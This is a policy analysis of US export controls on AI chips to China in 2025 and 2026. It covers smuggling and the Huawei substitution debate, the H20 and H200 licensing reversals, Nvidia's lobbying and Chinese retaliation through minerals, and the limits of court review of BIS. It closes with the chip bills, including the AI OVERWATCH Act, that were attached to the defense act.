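A developer short of chips can reserve most of them for one flagship model and still release something close to the US frontier, but it will have fewer left for experiments and for serving customers. China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. A shortage of computing power could be one cause, and lower prices in China could be another.

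A widening model gap could also mislead, because Chinese models might fall further behind for reasons other than the controls, such as less investment or US companies getting better at stopping distillation. To isolate the effect of the controls, researchers would need to know what Chinese developers would have built with unrestricted access to chips, and nobody can observe that.

### Do the controls slow China or speed up its substitutes?

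The high price of smuggled chips is some of the most direct evidence that the controls slow Chinese developers. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. At those prices, $1 billion buys between 20,000 and about 27,000 H100s, compared with 40,000 at the manufacturer's price of $25,000 each. Buyers would not pay so much more if they could easily get enough legal or Chinese-made chips. Saif Khan, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, said that Chinese companies' reliance on smuggled Blackwells shows their "massive shortfall" of domestic chips.

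Opponents of the controls can point to the size of the illegal trade. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes how Tencent used restricted chips and found ways around the rules, and argues that hardware controls are futile. Its evidence shows that the controls can be evaded, but they can still raise costs and reduce supply, so it doesn't follow that they are useless.

The stronger objection is that restricting Nvidia's H20 clearly gave Huawei customers it would otherwise have had to win. In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its main AI chip, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Within a year of the H20 restriction, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, which Epoch AI attributes to the pause in Nvidia's official exports.

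It is less clear that the restriction helped Huawei make more chips. Huawei's main chip in 2025 contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so part of its growth came from foreign parts it had stockpiled or smuggled. Extra customers cannot make up for missing memory, at least in the short run, but they can give Huawei and Chinese memory makers more money and confidence to invest. That effect would take years to appear.

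The two sides are partly talking about different controls. A ban on finished chips sends buyers to Huawei, but the controls on memory and chipmaking equipment limit how many of those buyers Huawei can supply. The argument that controls help China's industry is therefore much stronger against the chip ban than against the controls on memory and equipment.

The best evidence on this question would be whether Huawei could still sell every chip it made if Chinese companies could freely buy Nvidia's. If it could, the ban would be slowing China without helping Huawei much. The H200 approvals could have tested this, but Beijing held back most of the imports.

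It would also help to know when Chinese memory makers decided to expand. Plans made before December 2024 cannot be a response to the control on high-bandwidth memory, although they could be a response to earlier controls.

The chips Chinese developers choose are also evidence of how good the Chinese substitutes for Nvidia's chips are, but companies disclose little about those choices. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined 4,000 of the most downloaded models on its platform in May 2026 and found only one notable developer, Zhipu AI, that reported training on Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Ascend chips for some of the training of its V4 model. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* points out that "some of the training" could mean the expensive first stage or a much cheaper later one.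 If a Chinese company trained a leading model entirely on Huawei chips while it could still buy Nvidia's, that would be good evidence that the substitutes had caught up.

On present evidence, the controls have slowed China more than they have helped it. Huawei's output is still very small next to Nvidia's, and smugglers can still charge high prices. But this evidence covers only the first four years, and any benefits to Chinese industry would come later.

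### What repeated reversals do

Stockpiling can delay a control's effect by years. Huawei already had a large supply of Samsung's high-bandwidth memory when BIS restricted it. Epoch AI expects the last of that supply to go into chips made in 2026, together with smuggled memory. Huawei's output of 800,000 chips in 2025 therefore came too early to show whether the memory control was failing.

The H20 restriction had the same weakness. Chinese companies had already imported almost $18 billion worth of the chips, equal to about 220,000 H100s.

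Tightening a control can also create business for smugglers. The Financial Times reported that they brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, while the H20 was off the market. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the US government promised to allow H20 sales again, and it may have recovered once the Chinese government restricted the chip. Buyers who can get an acceptable chip legally have less reason to pay a smuggler, so a looser rule could reduce smuggling while increasing China's total supply.

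The H200 decision shows that a policy change can have a much larger effect than enforcement. In the few months to May 2026, BIS approved nearly 880,000 chips for China, each at least as powerful as an H100. Together they provide more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate of everything smuggled through 2025, and about as much as Huawei will produce in all of 2026.

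## Pressure from chip companies and from China

The officials who approved the H200 sales and the lawmakers who attacked the decision both said they wanted the United States to stay ahead in AI. They disagreed about whether selling chips to China helps or hurts that goal, and BIS has acted on each view at different times. Nvidia has argued for sales directly to President Trump. China has applied pressure through its control over minerals that US manufacturers need.

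### Two ways to keep a lead

One strategy is to deny China as much computing power as possible. China can't yet make enough good AI chips, so an imported chip probably adds to its total instead of replacing one of Huawei's. Chinese developers who are short of chips can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers. US companies benefit at once, while the main drawback, a stronger Huawei, would take years to appear, and controls on memory and chipmaking equipment delay it further. The strategy also doesn't depend on catching every smuggler. According to the Business Times opinion article *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, its supporters argue that the lead is worth defending even if enforcement is imperfect.

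The other strategy is to sell China older chips and withhold the newest. Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips write software for them and would have to pay to switch. Huawei then gets fewer orders, which leaves it less money and experience to improve its products, while Nvidia's sales help fund its next generation of chips. The US government can also threaten to cut off supply later, which would hurt China only if it still relied on US chips. Huang made part of this case to House members on 1 December 2026, saying that shutting Nvidia out of China would give Huawei a protected home market where it could grow, refine its chips and set global standards.

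The case for denying China advanced chips is stronger if the next few years of AI development matter most. Competition from Huawei is a greater concern if the rivalry lasts for decades.

Switching between keeping China dependent on US chips and denying it those chips weakens both strategies. Chinese companies will depend on US chips only if they trust the supply, and the H20 restriction of April 2025 gave them a reason to distrust it. Denial works only if the chips stay out of China, and the US government cannot recall those it licensed in 2026.

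### Who holds each view

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, favored denying China advanced chips. The policy's main supporters are now members of Congress from both parties. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, said that only Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, and his friends in the administration seemed willing to let China's military use US AI against the United States. That misdescribes supporters of sales, who mostly dispute how much a sale would help the military. Warren and Jim Banks, a Republican, have demanded a national security review of Nvidia's licenses for China.

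Anthropic has supported strict controls, and it has a commercial reason to want Chinese developers short of chips because it competes with them. The Institute for Progress and the Council on Foreign Relations have published estimates of how far Chinese chip production lags, and these estimates support the case for denying China advanced chips.

Trump, his former AI adviser David Sacks and Huang have argued for selling chips to China. On 16 November, the day the remote-access rule became public, Trump said of less advanced chips, "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. *Whack-a-Chip* also argues that hardware controls are futile. That is a reason not to deny China chips, but it doesn't show that selling them would make China dependent.

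Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent combines the two views. On 20 November he said that the existing limits on chip sales were adequate and that "the remote access has been curtailed" (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). In other words, Chinese companies may apply to buy older chips but should not be able to rent large numbers of newer ones abroad.

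The Biden administration's rules of 2022 to 2024 followed the denial strategy. The H200 policy of January 2026 followed the dependence strategy, at least according to the reasons officials gave. But in 2025 the government traded away several measures for concessions unrelated to AI. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) says that in 2025 and early 2026 the government increasingly used export controls as a tool of foreign policy rather than mainly of national security.

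### What Nvidia did and what followed

Huang met Trump late in 2025, at about the time the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act was dropped from the annual defense bill. The act would have given US buyers of AI chips priority over foreign ones. Trump announced H200 sales to China on 8 December.

This sequence is consistent with successful lobbying but doesn't prove it. The administration probably had its own reasons to oppose the act, since it was about to allow sales the act would have restricted, and no president could have repealed the act alone. A month later, BIS also adopted part of the act's aim by requiring that exports under H200 licenses not delay any US customer's order. So if Nvidia did get the act removed, it still faced a similar requirement, though one that BIS can drop at any time.

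Other evidence of access raises the same difficulty:

- Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has pointed to Nvidia's reported gift of $25 million toward a new White House ballroom. He says it came months before the H200 approval.
- Huang traveled with Trump in China, according to Meeks's account of testimony by Nvidia's general counsel, reported in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).
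- Nvidia consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and other Chinese companies about the proposed license terms for the H200. Seattle Chinese Times' *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China* (2026), which summarizes Reuters, says it is unclear whether their suggestions affected the final terms.
- Trump called Huang twice after he resigned in November 2026 and pressed Nvidia's board to take him back. Huang testified that he did not believe Trump expected anything in return and did not know that Trump had a stake in Nvidia, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*.

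Companies often ask customers about new rules, but these customers were among those the license conditions were meant to restrain. The consultation is therefore more troubling than the travel, even if it changed nothing.

Nvidia clearly had influence, but not enough to stop the government from restricting the H20, putting a tariff on H200s bound for China and then limiting the rental business of some of Nvidia's largest Asian customers. Records of Nvidia's meetings, or testimony from the lawmakers who took the GAIN AI Act out of the bill, would be much better evidence of that influence than the order of events. Democrats will be able to subpoena the records and testimony when they take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027.

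Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family could gain from a trade that his department regulates. Lutnick ran the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald for decades before handing it to his sons. *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a *New York Times* finding that Cantor had worked with Southeast Asian data center companies that serve Chinese clients. One of them, Bitdeer, is building a data center in Malaysia, and Cantor acted as a sales agent for its share offering of up to $1 billion. These ties don't show that Lutnick acted on his family's interest.

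### How China gained leverage

China can retaliate against chip controls by restricting exports of materials. In December 2024, it responded to the Biden administration's widening chip controls by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these minerals in semiconductors, satellites and military equipment. According to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), China produced 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025 and 36 percent of its mined antimony. A US company that loses its Chinese antimony can turn to other producing countries, but newly produced gallium has almost no other source, so the company would need existing stocks or supplies that reached it through a third country.

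In 2025 China used rare earths, a group of metals needed for the strong magnets in motors and weapons, as leverage. That summer, the US government promised licenses for the H20 and lifted its restriction on chip-design software as China agreed to release rare earths and magnets.

A larger exchange followed on 9 October 2025, ten days after BIS's affiliates rule took effect, when China announced new controls on rare earths and magnets that were to apply worldwide. The timing suggests that China was responding to the rule, although the two governments had other trade disputes at the time.

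Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States suspended the affiliates rule, and in exchange China suspended its rare-earth restrictions, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). China also agreed to issue general licenses for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to US users, which, according to Squire Patton Boggs (2025), effectively removed some controls in place since 2023.

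Both governments kept their restrictions in reserve, and they have since extended the suspensions:

| Restriction | Introduced | Suspended since | Current suspension ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| US affiliates rule | September 2025 | November 2025 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's wider rare-earth controls | October 2025 | November 2025 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | December 2024 | November 2025 | 27 January 2027 |

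Several other Chinese measures would also return on 10 January, including a 24 percent tariff on US goods, port fees for ships with US links and sanctions on US companies, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investor website.

### The events of November 2026

Until November 2026 the Trump administration had mostly tried to protect the truce. It then tightened its chip controls three days before a summit with Xi:

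- 3 November: Republicans lose the midterm elections, held halfway through Trump's term.
- 5 November: BIS issues its extension of the affiliates rule's suspension.
- 12 November: Huang resigns from Nvidia.
- 16 November: BIS makes the remote-access rule public, and Trump leaves for Asia.
- 19 November: The rule takes effect, and Trump meets Xi in Shenzhen.
- 23 November: Nvidia's board reinstates Huang, and BIS adds Megaspeed to the Entity List.
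- 24 November: China extends its suspension of the minerals ban.
- 30 November: China announces export controls on some robots.

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the remote-access rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content. BIS had spent about half a year on its 2022 rule, so officials could hardly have written this one from scratch in the four days after Huang resigned. The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and the House had already passed a bill on remote access, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). But the rule left important terms undefined, which suggests officials hurried to finish it. Chen Hong, a professor at East China Normal University quoted by Global Times,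 said it was "issued rather hastily" and blamed domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles".

Congress may have added to the pressure. On 15 November, Bloomberg reported that lawmakers could pass a bill restricting chips and chipmaking equipment within weeks. Bessent argued the same day that no legislation was necessary. According to Stanciuc, he said "We have all the rules we need" and that they only had to be enforced. The next day, BIS released a new rule that his department had helped write. Global Times, citing Politico, reported that he had pushed it through. His remark and his support for the rule are consistent if he wanted to head off a law, because the administration can suspend a rule without asking Congress.

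### Why China held back

China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed, and threatened countermeasures. The easiest way to retaliate was to let the suspension of the minerals ban end on 27 November, but the ministry extended the suspension three days before then. Shortly afterward, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets, which helped fulfill a pledge from a summit in May, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

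Chinese officials seem to have hoped that Trump would restrain the rest of his government. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told Bloomberg that China was showing "some patience" while the United States decided what it wanted. According to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said officials in Beijing blamed the new restrictions on divisions in the administration, so they had a reason to preserve the relationship with Trump. Xi also has to prepare for a party congress in 2027, where he is expected to win a fourth term.

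Huang's return may have encouraged this approach. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called the return "a huge victory" for China because it showed that Trump still believed in selling technology there. He thought China had probably already planned the extension but might have announced it early to send Trump a message. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University disagreed that China was rewarding Huang's return. He said China was keeping the AI dispute separate from the truce and retaining "a re-escalation switch" in case the next US restriction went further.

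China also does not yet know how much the rule will harm its companies. The Institute for Progress had forecast that rented data centers abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and that smuggling would supply another 7 percent. A fully enforced rule would therefore hurt, but operators with existing Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get licenses, and BIS might grant many of them.

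China also has a longer-term reason for restraint. If it cuts off gallium, US companies have a reason to pay for new sources, and China could lose its leverage. A US ban on chips similarly gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei.

The robot controls are harder to interpret. From 29 December, exporters will need licenses for certain legged robots, their joints and related software. The commerce ministry said the robots had military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and that it had told some other governments in advance, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) describes the controls as retaliation for US restrictions on foreign robots in July. They could also be a delayed response to the chip rule, but neither the ministry's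 explanation nor the choice of product supports that reading. The controls hurt Chinese companies too. The robot maker Unitree earns more than 40 percent of its revenue abroad, and its shares fell 8 percent, according to The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026).

### How far retaliation deters US controls

China has had mixed results in pressing the United States to drop its export controls:

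| US measure | Chinese pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Control on high-bandwidth memory, December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | Still in force |
| License requirement for the H20, April 2025 | Limits on rare-earth exports | Licenses promised after 96 days |
| Letters on chip-design software, May 2025 | Limits on magnet exports | Withdrawn in early July 2025 |
| Affiliates rule, September 2025 | Worldwide rare-earth controls | Suspended after 42 days |
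| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Protest and a threat of countermeasures | In force on 4 December 2026 |

The three successes all involved rare earths or magnets. That may be because these restrictions threatened a wider range of US manufacturers than the 2024 minerals ban did. Alternatively, the United States may have given up the measures it cared about least. Bessent called the H20 restriction a "negotiating chip", whereas the memory control limits how many AI chips Huawei can make. Five cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

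They also leave out any restriction that US officials considered but dropped for fear of retaliation. Successful deterrence would have this effect, and the 410 days in which BIS added no companies to the Entity List may be a sign of it.

The threat of Chinese retaliation did not stop the administration from issuing the November rule once political pressure at home was strong enough. Bessent, who had announced the truce's extension in September, knew the risks and reportedly pushed for the rule anyway. He may have expected China not to retaliate, and the administration made it easier for China to hold back by leaving the affiliates rule suspended and the H200 policy unchanged. This suggests that China's leverage is better at protecting concessions it has negotiated than at preventing new chip controls.

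Trump has said Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The two leaders could agree to suspend the remote-access rule, which BIS could do as quickly as it suspended the affiliates rule. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer expects to finish an investigation into manufacturing overcapacity by the end of the year, which could lead to new tariffs on Chinese goods. Zhou said China's response would depend on the harm to Chinese companies. But China's suspensions of its rare-earth controls and minerals ban both end before the February deadline for data centers, so China will have to decide whether to extend them before it knows how strictly BIS will enforce the remote-access rule.

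## What courts and Congress can do

Courts have done little to limit BIS's power over chip exports, because ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from the usual kind of lawsuit against a federal agency. Congress can override BIS by passing a law, and on 4 December 2026 it was close to doing so. Its leaders had agreed to include three chip bills in the annual defense act, though they had not released the final text.

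### Claims a company can still bring

Even under ECRA, a company can argue that BIS violated the Constitution or acted "ultra vires", meaning clearly outside the powers Congress gave it. The company can also defend itself if the government fines or prosecutes it.

In 2019 FedEx brought an ultra vires claim, arguing that BIS had exceeded its legal authority by holding carriers liable for delivering illegal exports even if they did not know what was in the packages. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed to consider the claim but rejected it. FedEx would have had to show that BIS had plainly violated a clear and specific limit in ECRA, which contains few such limits. The same court refused to suspend the Entity List entry of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that said BIS could not list companies over human rights.

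The phone maker Xiaomi successfully challenged the Defense Department, which lacks BIS's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act. In January 2021 the department named Xiaomi a Chinese military company, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. Xiaomi sued under the Act, and within two months a judge blocked the decision because the evidence was too weak. The department removed Xiaomi from its list that May. If BIS had put Xiaomi on the Entity List on the same evidence, the company could not have used the Act to challenge that evidence.

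Companies have better grounds to challenge the November 2026 remote-access rule than most other controls. They could dispute whether ECRA covers rentals and whether BIS gave fair warning of its 50 percent limit for past rentals. A control on model weights would raise a free-speech question instead. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects computer source code as speech, but it is unsettled whether that reasoning extends to model weights, which are numbers learned in training.

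### Why companies rarely sue

A lawsuit is usually too slow to help. FedEx waited three years for its appeal decision, whereas the H20 restriction lasted 96 days before officials promised licenses. A judge can suspend a measure while a case continues, but the company suing must show that it will probably win, and judges are reluctant to second-guess officials on national security.

Chip companies also need BIS's goodwill. Nvidia asks BIS for licenses, exceptions and advice on what the rules mean, and BIS can delay any of these without giving a reason that a court could review. Nvidia had permission to keep developing the H100 six days after the August 2022 letter, whereas a lawsuit probably would not have reached a first hearing in that time.

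### Are payments for licenses legal?

The government's plan to take 15 percent of H20 revenue faced two legal objections. The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state, and ECRA forbids fees in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a license application.

The Supreme Court has strictly enforced the constitutional ban on export taxes. In 1998, in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.*, it struck down a harbor charge of 0.125 percent of the value of exported cargo. The government called the charge a fee for using the port, but the Court held that cargo value was a poor measure of how much an exporter used it. The H20 payment was set at 15 percent, 120 times the harbor rate, and reviewing a license for a $100 million sale does not cost BIS $15 million.

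The government's best argument, that the payment was voluntary because no regulation required it, is not very convincing. Nvidia could not lawfully ship without a license from the same government that expected the money. In August 2025, the White House said the Commerce Department was still working out the arrangement's legality.

The 25 percent charge on the H200 is easier to defend. It is a tariff on imports, which the Constitution allows, and customs officials collect it whether or not BIS has received an application. But it falls mainly on chips for export, which BIS's licensing policy routes through the United States. Khawam (2026) notes in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that critics have questioned whether the tariff is legal. A court might see an export tax if it considered the tariff together with the licensing policy, but it would probably see an ordinary import duty if it considered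 the tariff alone, since Congress has long decided when importers may reclaim duties on goods they re-export.

A challenger would first need standing, which requires an injury that the payment caused and a court could remedy. Nvidia and AMD have the best claim to standing because they make the payments. But Nvidia has little reason to risk its licenses by suing. The 15 percent share of its H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 would have been only $7.5 million. Even if Nvidia had owed the tariff on all $2.4 billion of the Hopper products it reported selling to China in November 2026, the bill would have been about $600 million, or half a percent of its revenue that quarter.

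People who oppose the sales would have a harder time suing. A US AI developer could say that H200s help its Chinese competitors, but that harm comes from the license, and striking down the payment would only make the chips cheaper to export. Taxpayers generally cannot sue over how the government raises money, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that individual members of Congress usually cannot sue over a loss of legislative power. The payments could therefore be illegal without a court ever ruling that they are.

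### How Congress reviews arms sales

Congress has a procedure for reviewing individual arms exports, and supporters of the AI OVERWATCH Act want to use it for chips. The procedure has applied to arms sales since 1976, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group.

The president must notify Congress 30 days before approving a major sale, or 15 days for NATO members and some other allies. Congress can then block the sale with a joint resolution of disapproval, which both chambers must pass and the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

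Until the 1980s, Congress could block an arms sale with a resolution that never went to the president. The Supreme Court ruled out such resolutions in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case in which the House alone had overturned the government's decision not to deport an immigrant. The Court held that Congress can change someone's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Congress rewrote the arms-sales procedure in 1986 to comply.

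Khawam counts about 300 resolutions of disapproval under the arms-sales law, none of which has stopped a sale. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate fell well short of overriding the vetoes.

Even so, presidents do change or delay sales because of Congress. The State Department usually tells the committees about a sale 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. If a senior member objects, the department generally delays the notice while the two sides negotiate. This custom depends on both sides cooperating. In February 2025 the administration ignored an objection and formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. Khawam doubts that a similar custom would develop for chips, because the AI OVERWATCH Act is meant to restrain an administration that opposes its purpose.

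A statutory ban shifts the burden of winning votes in Congress from opponents of a sale to the president. Under a notice procedure, opponents need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Under a ban, the president needs a majority in both chambers to change the law, and in practice usually 60 votes in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January. They would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to override a veto, but they could keep an existing ban by declining to repeal it.

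### Two precedents from the 1990s

Congress used both methods during the disputes over computers and satellites. The defense authorization act for fiscal 1998 required sellers to notify the Commerce Department before exporting computers above 2,000 MTOPS to China, Russia and several dozen other countries. If one of the reviewing departments objected within ten days, the seller needed a license. The president could raise the 2,000-MTOPS threshold only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days.

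In July 1999 the Clinton administration decided to raise the computer performance threshold for export controls to 6,500 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), but the change could not take effect until January 2000. Congress shortened the waiting period to 60 days later in 2000 because computers were improving so quickly. The waiting period delayed looser controls but did not prevent them, and it applied only to loosening, so the president could still tighten a control at once.

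After US companies were accused of helping China improve its rockets, Congress moved control of commercial satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the State Department. It did this in the defense act for fiscal 1999, which classified the satellites as defense articles, and did not let the president reverse the change until January 2013. For much of that time, US manufacturers complained that European competitors were selling satellites advertised as free of controlled US parts.

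### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Representative Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act ten days after Trump announced the H200 sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which Mast chairs, approved it by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026, with one member voting present. Its main provisions have changed several times:

- The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), required 30 days' notice to two committees before BIS licensed an advanced chip for China or five other countries. Congress could block the license with a joint resolution, and borrowed the arms-sales rules to speed up the vote.
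- The committee's January version also required BIS to refuse every license for the most powerful chips.
- The Senate version of 30 April, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), kept the notice and the mandatory refusals but left out the joint resolution.
- Mast's June proposal for the defense act, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), included the joint resolution, but its clause on the subject omitted the rules for a quick vote.

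How far the bill would let Congress block licenses depends on which version becomes law. Under the Senate text, the committees would learn about a sale in advance, but Congress could stop it only by passing an ordinary law. The joint resolution in the House versions would also be hard to use, because Congress must enact it within the 30 days. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure. If he used all ten, both chambers would have less than three weeks to pass the resolution and override his veto.

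The April and June texts divide chips into "covered" chips, which BIS may license after notifying Congress, and "restricted" chips, which it must refuse. A data-center chip is restricted if it has a TPP of 21,000 or more, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 21. Lower limits, the same as those in BIS's 2023 test, apply to chips first marketed after 1 January 2026. The results for Nvidia's chips are:

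| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Covered, because of its fast memory |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Covered |
| B200 | About 36,000 | Not needed | Restricted |
| A new chip with the H200's specifications | 15,832 | 19.4 | Restricted, because of its date |

The date rule targets products like the H20, but the test for restricted chips does not include memory. Nvidia could release a new chip with the H20's TPP and density but much faster memory, and BIS could still license it after notifying Congress.

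For covered chips, the certifications could matter more than the vote. BIS would have to certify that the government has no information that the buyer supports China's military, intelligence or surveillance, even indirectly. BIS would find that difficult to certify for Tencent or Alibaba, which the Defense Department has identified as having military ties. It would also have to certify that the sale will not reduce the US advantage in total computing power, although any chip sent to China adds to China's total. An official who took these conditions literally could approve very little. But the bill would become part of ECRA, so ECRA's exemption from ordinary court review would presumably apply, making a careless certification hard to challenge.

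Both texts would also cancel existing licenses for covered chips, including unused approvals for the H200 and MI325X. BIS would then refuse all applications until 14 days after the Commerce Department sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The strategy has no deadline, so an administration that wanted to resume sales could write it quickly. BIS could not change the chip thresholds for 24 months after Commerce submitted the strategy. If Commerce submitted it in January 2027, the thresholds would stay fixed until January 2029, the month Trump leaves office.

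### How long the Blackwell ban would last

Reports differ on how long the proposed ban on chips such as Nvidia's Blackwells would last. In July, negotiators cut it from two years to 18 months, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item posted by Senator Jim Banks's office. Banks's summary in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) also gives 18 months. Eastland reported on 4 December that the ban would last "at least 18 months", but Lau and colleagues describe the version that lawmakers circulated in November as permanent.

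The difference may lie in what expires. In the April text, the freeze on the thresholds expires but BIS's duty to refuse licenses does not. If the final version works the same way, with a freeze of 18 months instead of 24, the ban would have no end date, but BIS could redefine which chips it covers after that. If the ban itself expires after 18 months and the act becomes law in late December, BIS could consider Blackwell licenses from June 2028, about seven months before the end of Trump's term.

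### The other bills

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track advanced chips abroad. As introduced in May 2025, it gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the version offered for the House defense bill in June 2026, begins with assessing possible methods and consulting the public. According to Eastland, the measure now accepts either location tracking or inventory monitoring. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but that objection became much weaker when Nvidia announced its own tracking requirement on 30 November.

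The MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment, would have US officials first negotiate with allies to bring their controls closer to US ones. If that failed, the administration would have to apply US controls to foreign companies' machines, a step the US avoided with Japan and the Netherlands in 2022. An earlier version of the bill barred companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in Chinese factories. The current version would require them to get US permission, so BIS could decide case by case how long those machines keep working.

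The Remote Access Security Act would close the gap in BIS's authority over rented computing power. The House passed one version in September 2024 and another in January 2026, the second by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate has passed neither. The bill would allow, but not require, BIS to demand a license for remote access if it found a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). It would mainly strengthen the legal basis for the November 2026 rule, since BIS would no longer have to treat a rental as an export or transfer of hardware.

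| Bill | Furthest vote | Defense act on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | House Foreign Affairs Committee, 42–2 | Cleared for the final text |
| Chip Security Act | Approved by the same committee | Cleared for the final text |
| MATCH Act | Approved by the same committee | Cleared for the final text |
| Remote Access Security Act | Full House, 369–22 | Not cleared as a separate bill, but the AI OVERWATCH Act now has provisions on remote access |

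### The defense act

Few export control bills become law on their own, so their sponsors try to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) announced success prematurely in July. The chip bills were in a package of amendments that the Senate had not yet adopted, and Democrats had just voted against opening debate on the whole act because of its cost and the war with Iran. The House passed its own version without comparable chip provisions. In mid-October the Senate still had only its committee's text, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

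The Nvidia scandal then led House Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries to support chip restrictions in the final act. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last necessary approval on 3 December. By then, unlike the GAIN AI Act in 2025, the bills had survived the stage at which the White House usually lobbies for changes.

Trump could still veto the act. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* that the president would have to accept almost anything in it, because he wants more defense spending and money for the Iran war. History mostly supports West, though Trump vetoed the defense act in December 2020 and Congress overrode him within ten days.

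### Speed against durability

BIS opened China to H200 exports 38 days after Trump's announcement. Mast's committee voted on a bill in response six days later, which is fast for Congress. But the bill had not reached the House floor by 11 May, when BIS had approved nearly 880,000 chips, and on 4 December it was 351 days old. The House first voted on remote access 26 months before BIS's own rule took effect. Without the scandal of November 2026, the bills would probably have waited months or years longer.

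Lawmakers can pressure officials much faster than they can legislate. About an hour after Scott's subpoena threat, the White House confirmed that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would testify, according to IBTimes UK. A hearing can make officials more cautious about granting further licenses, though it cannot revoke existing ones.

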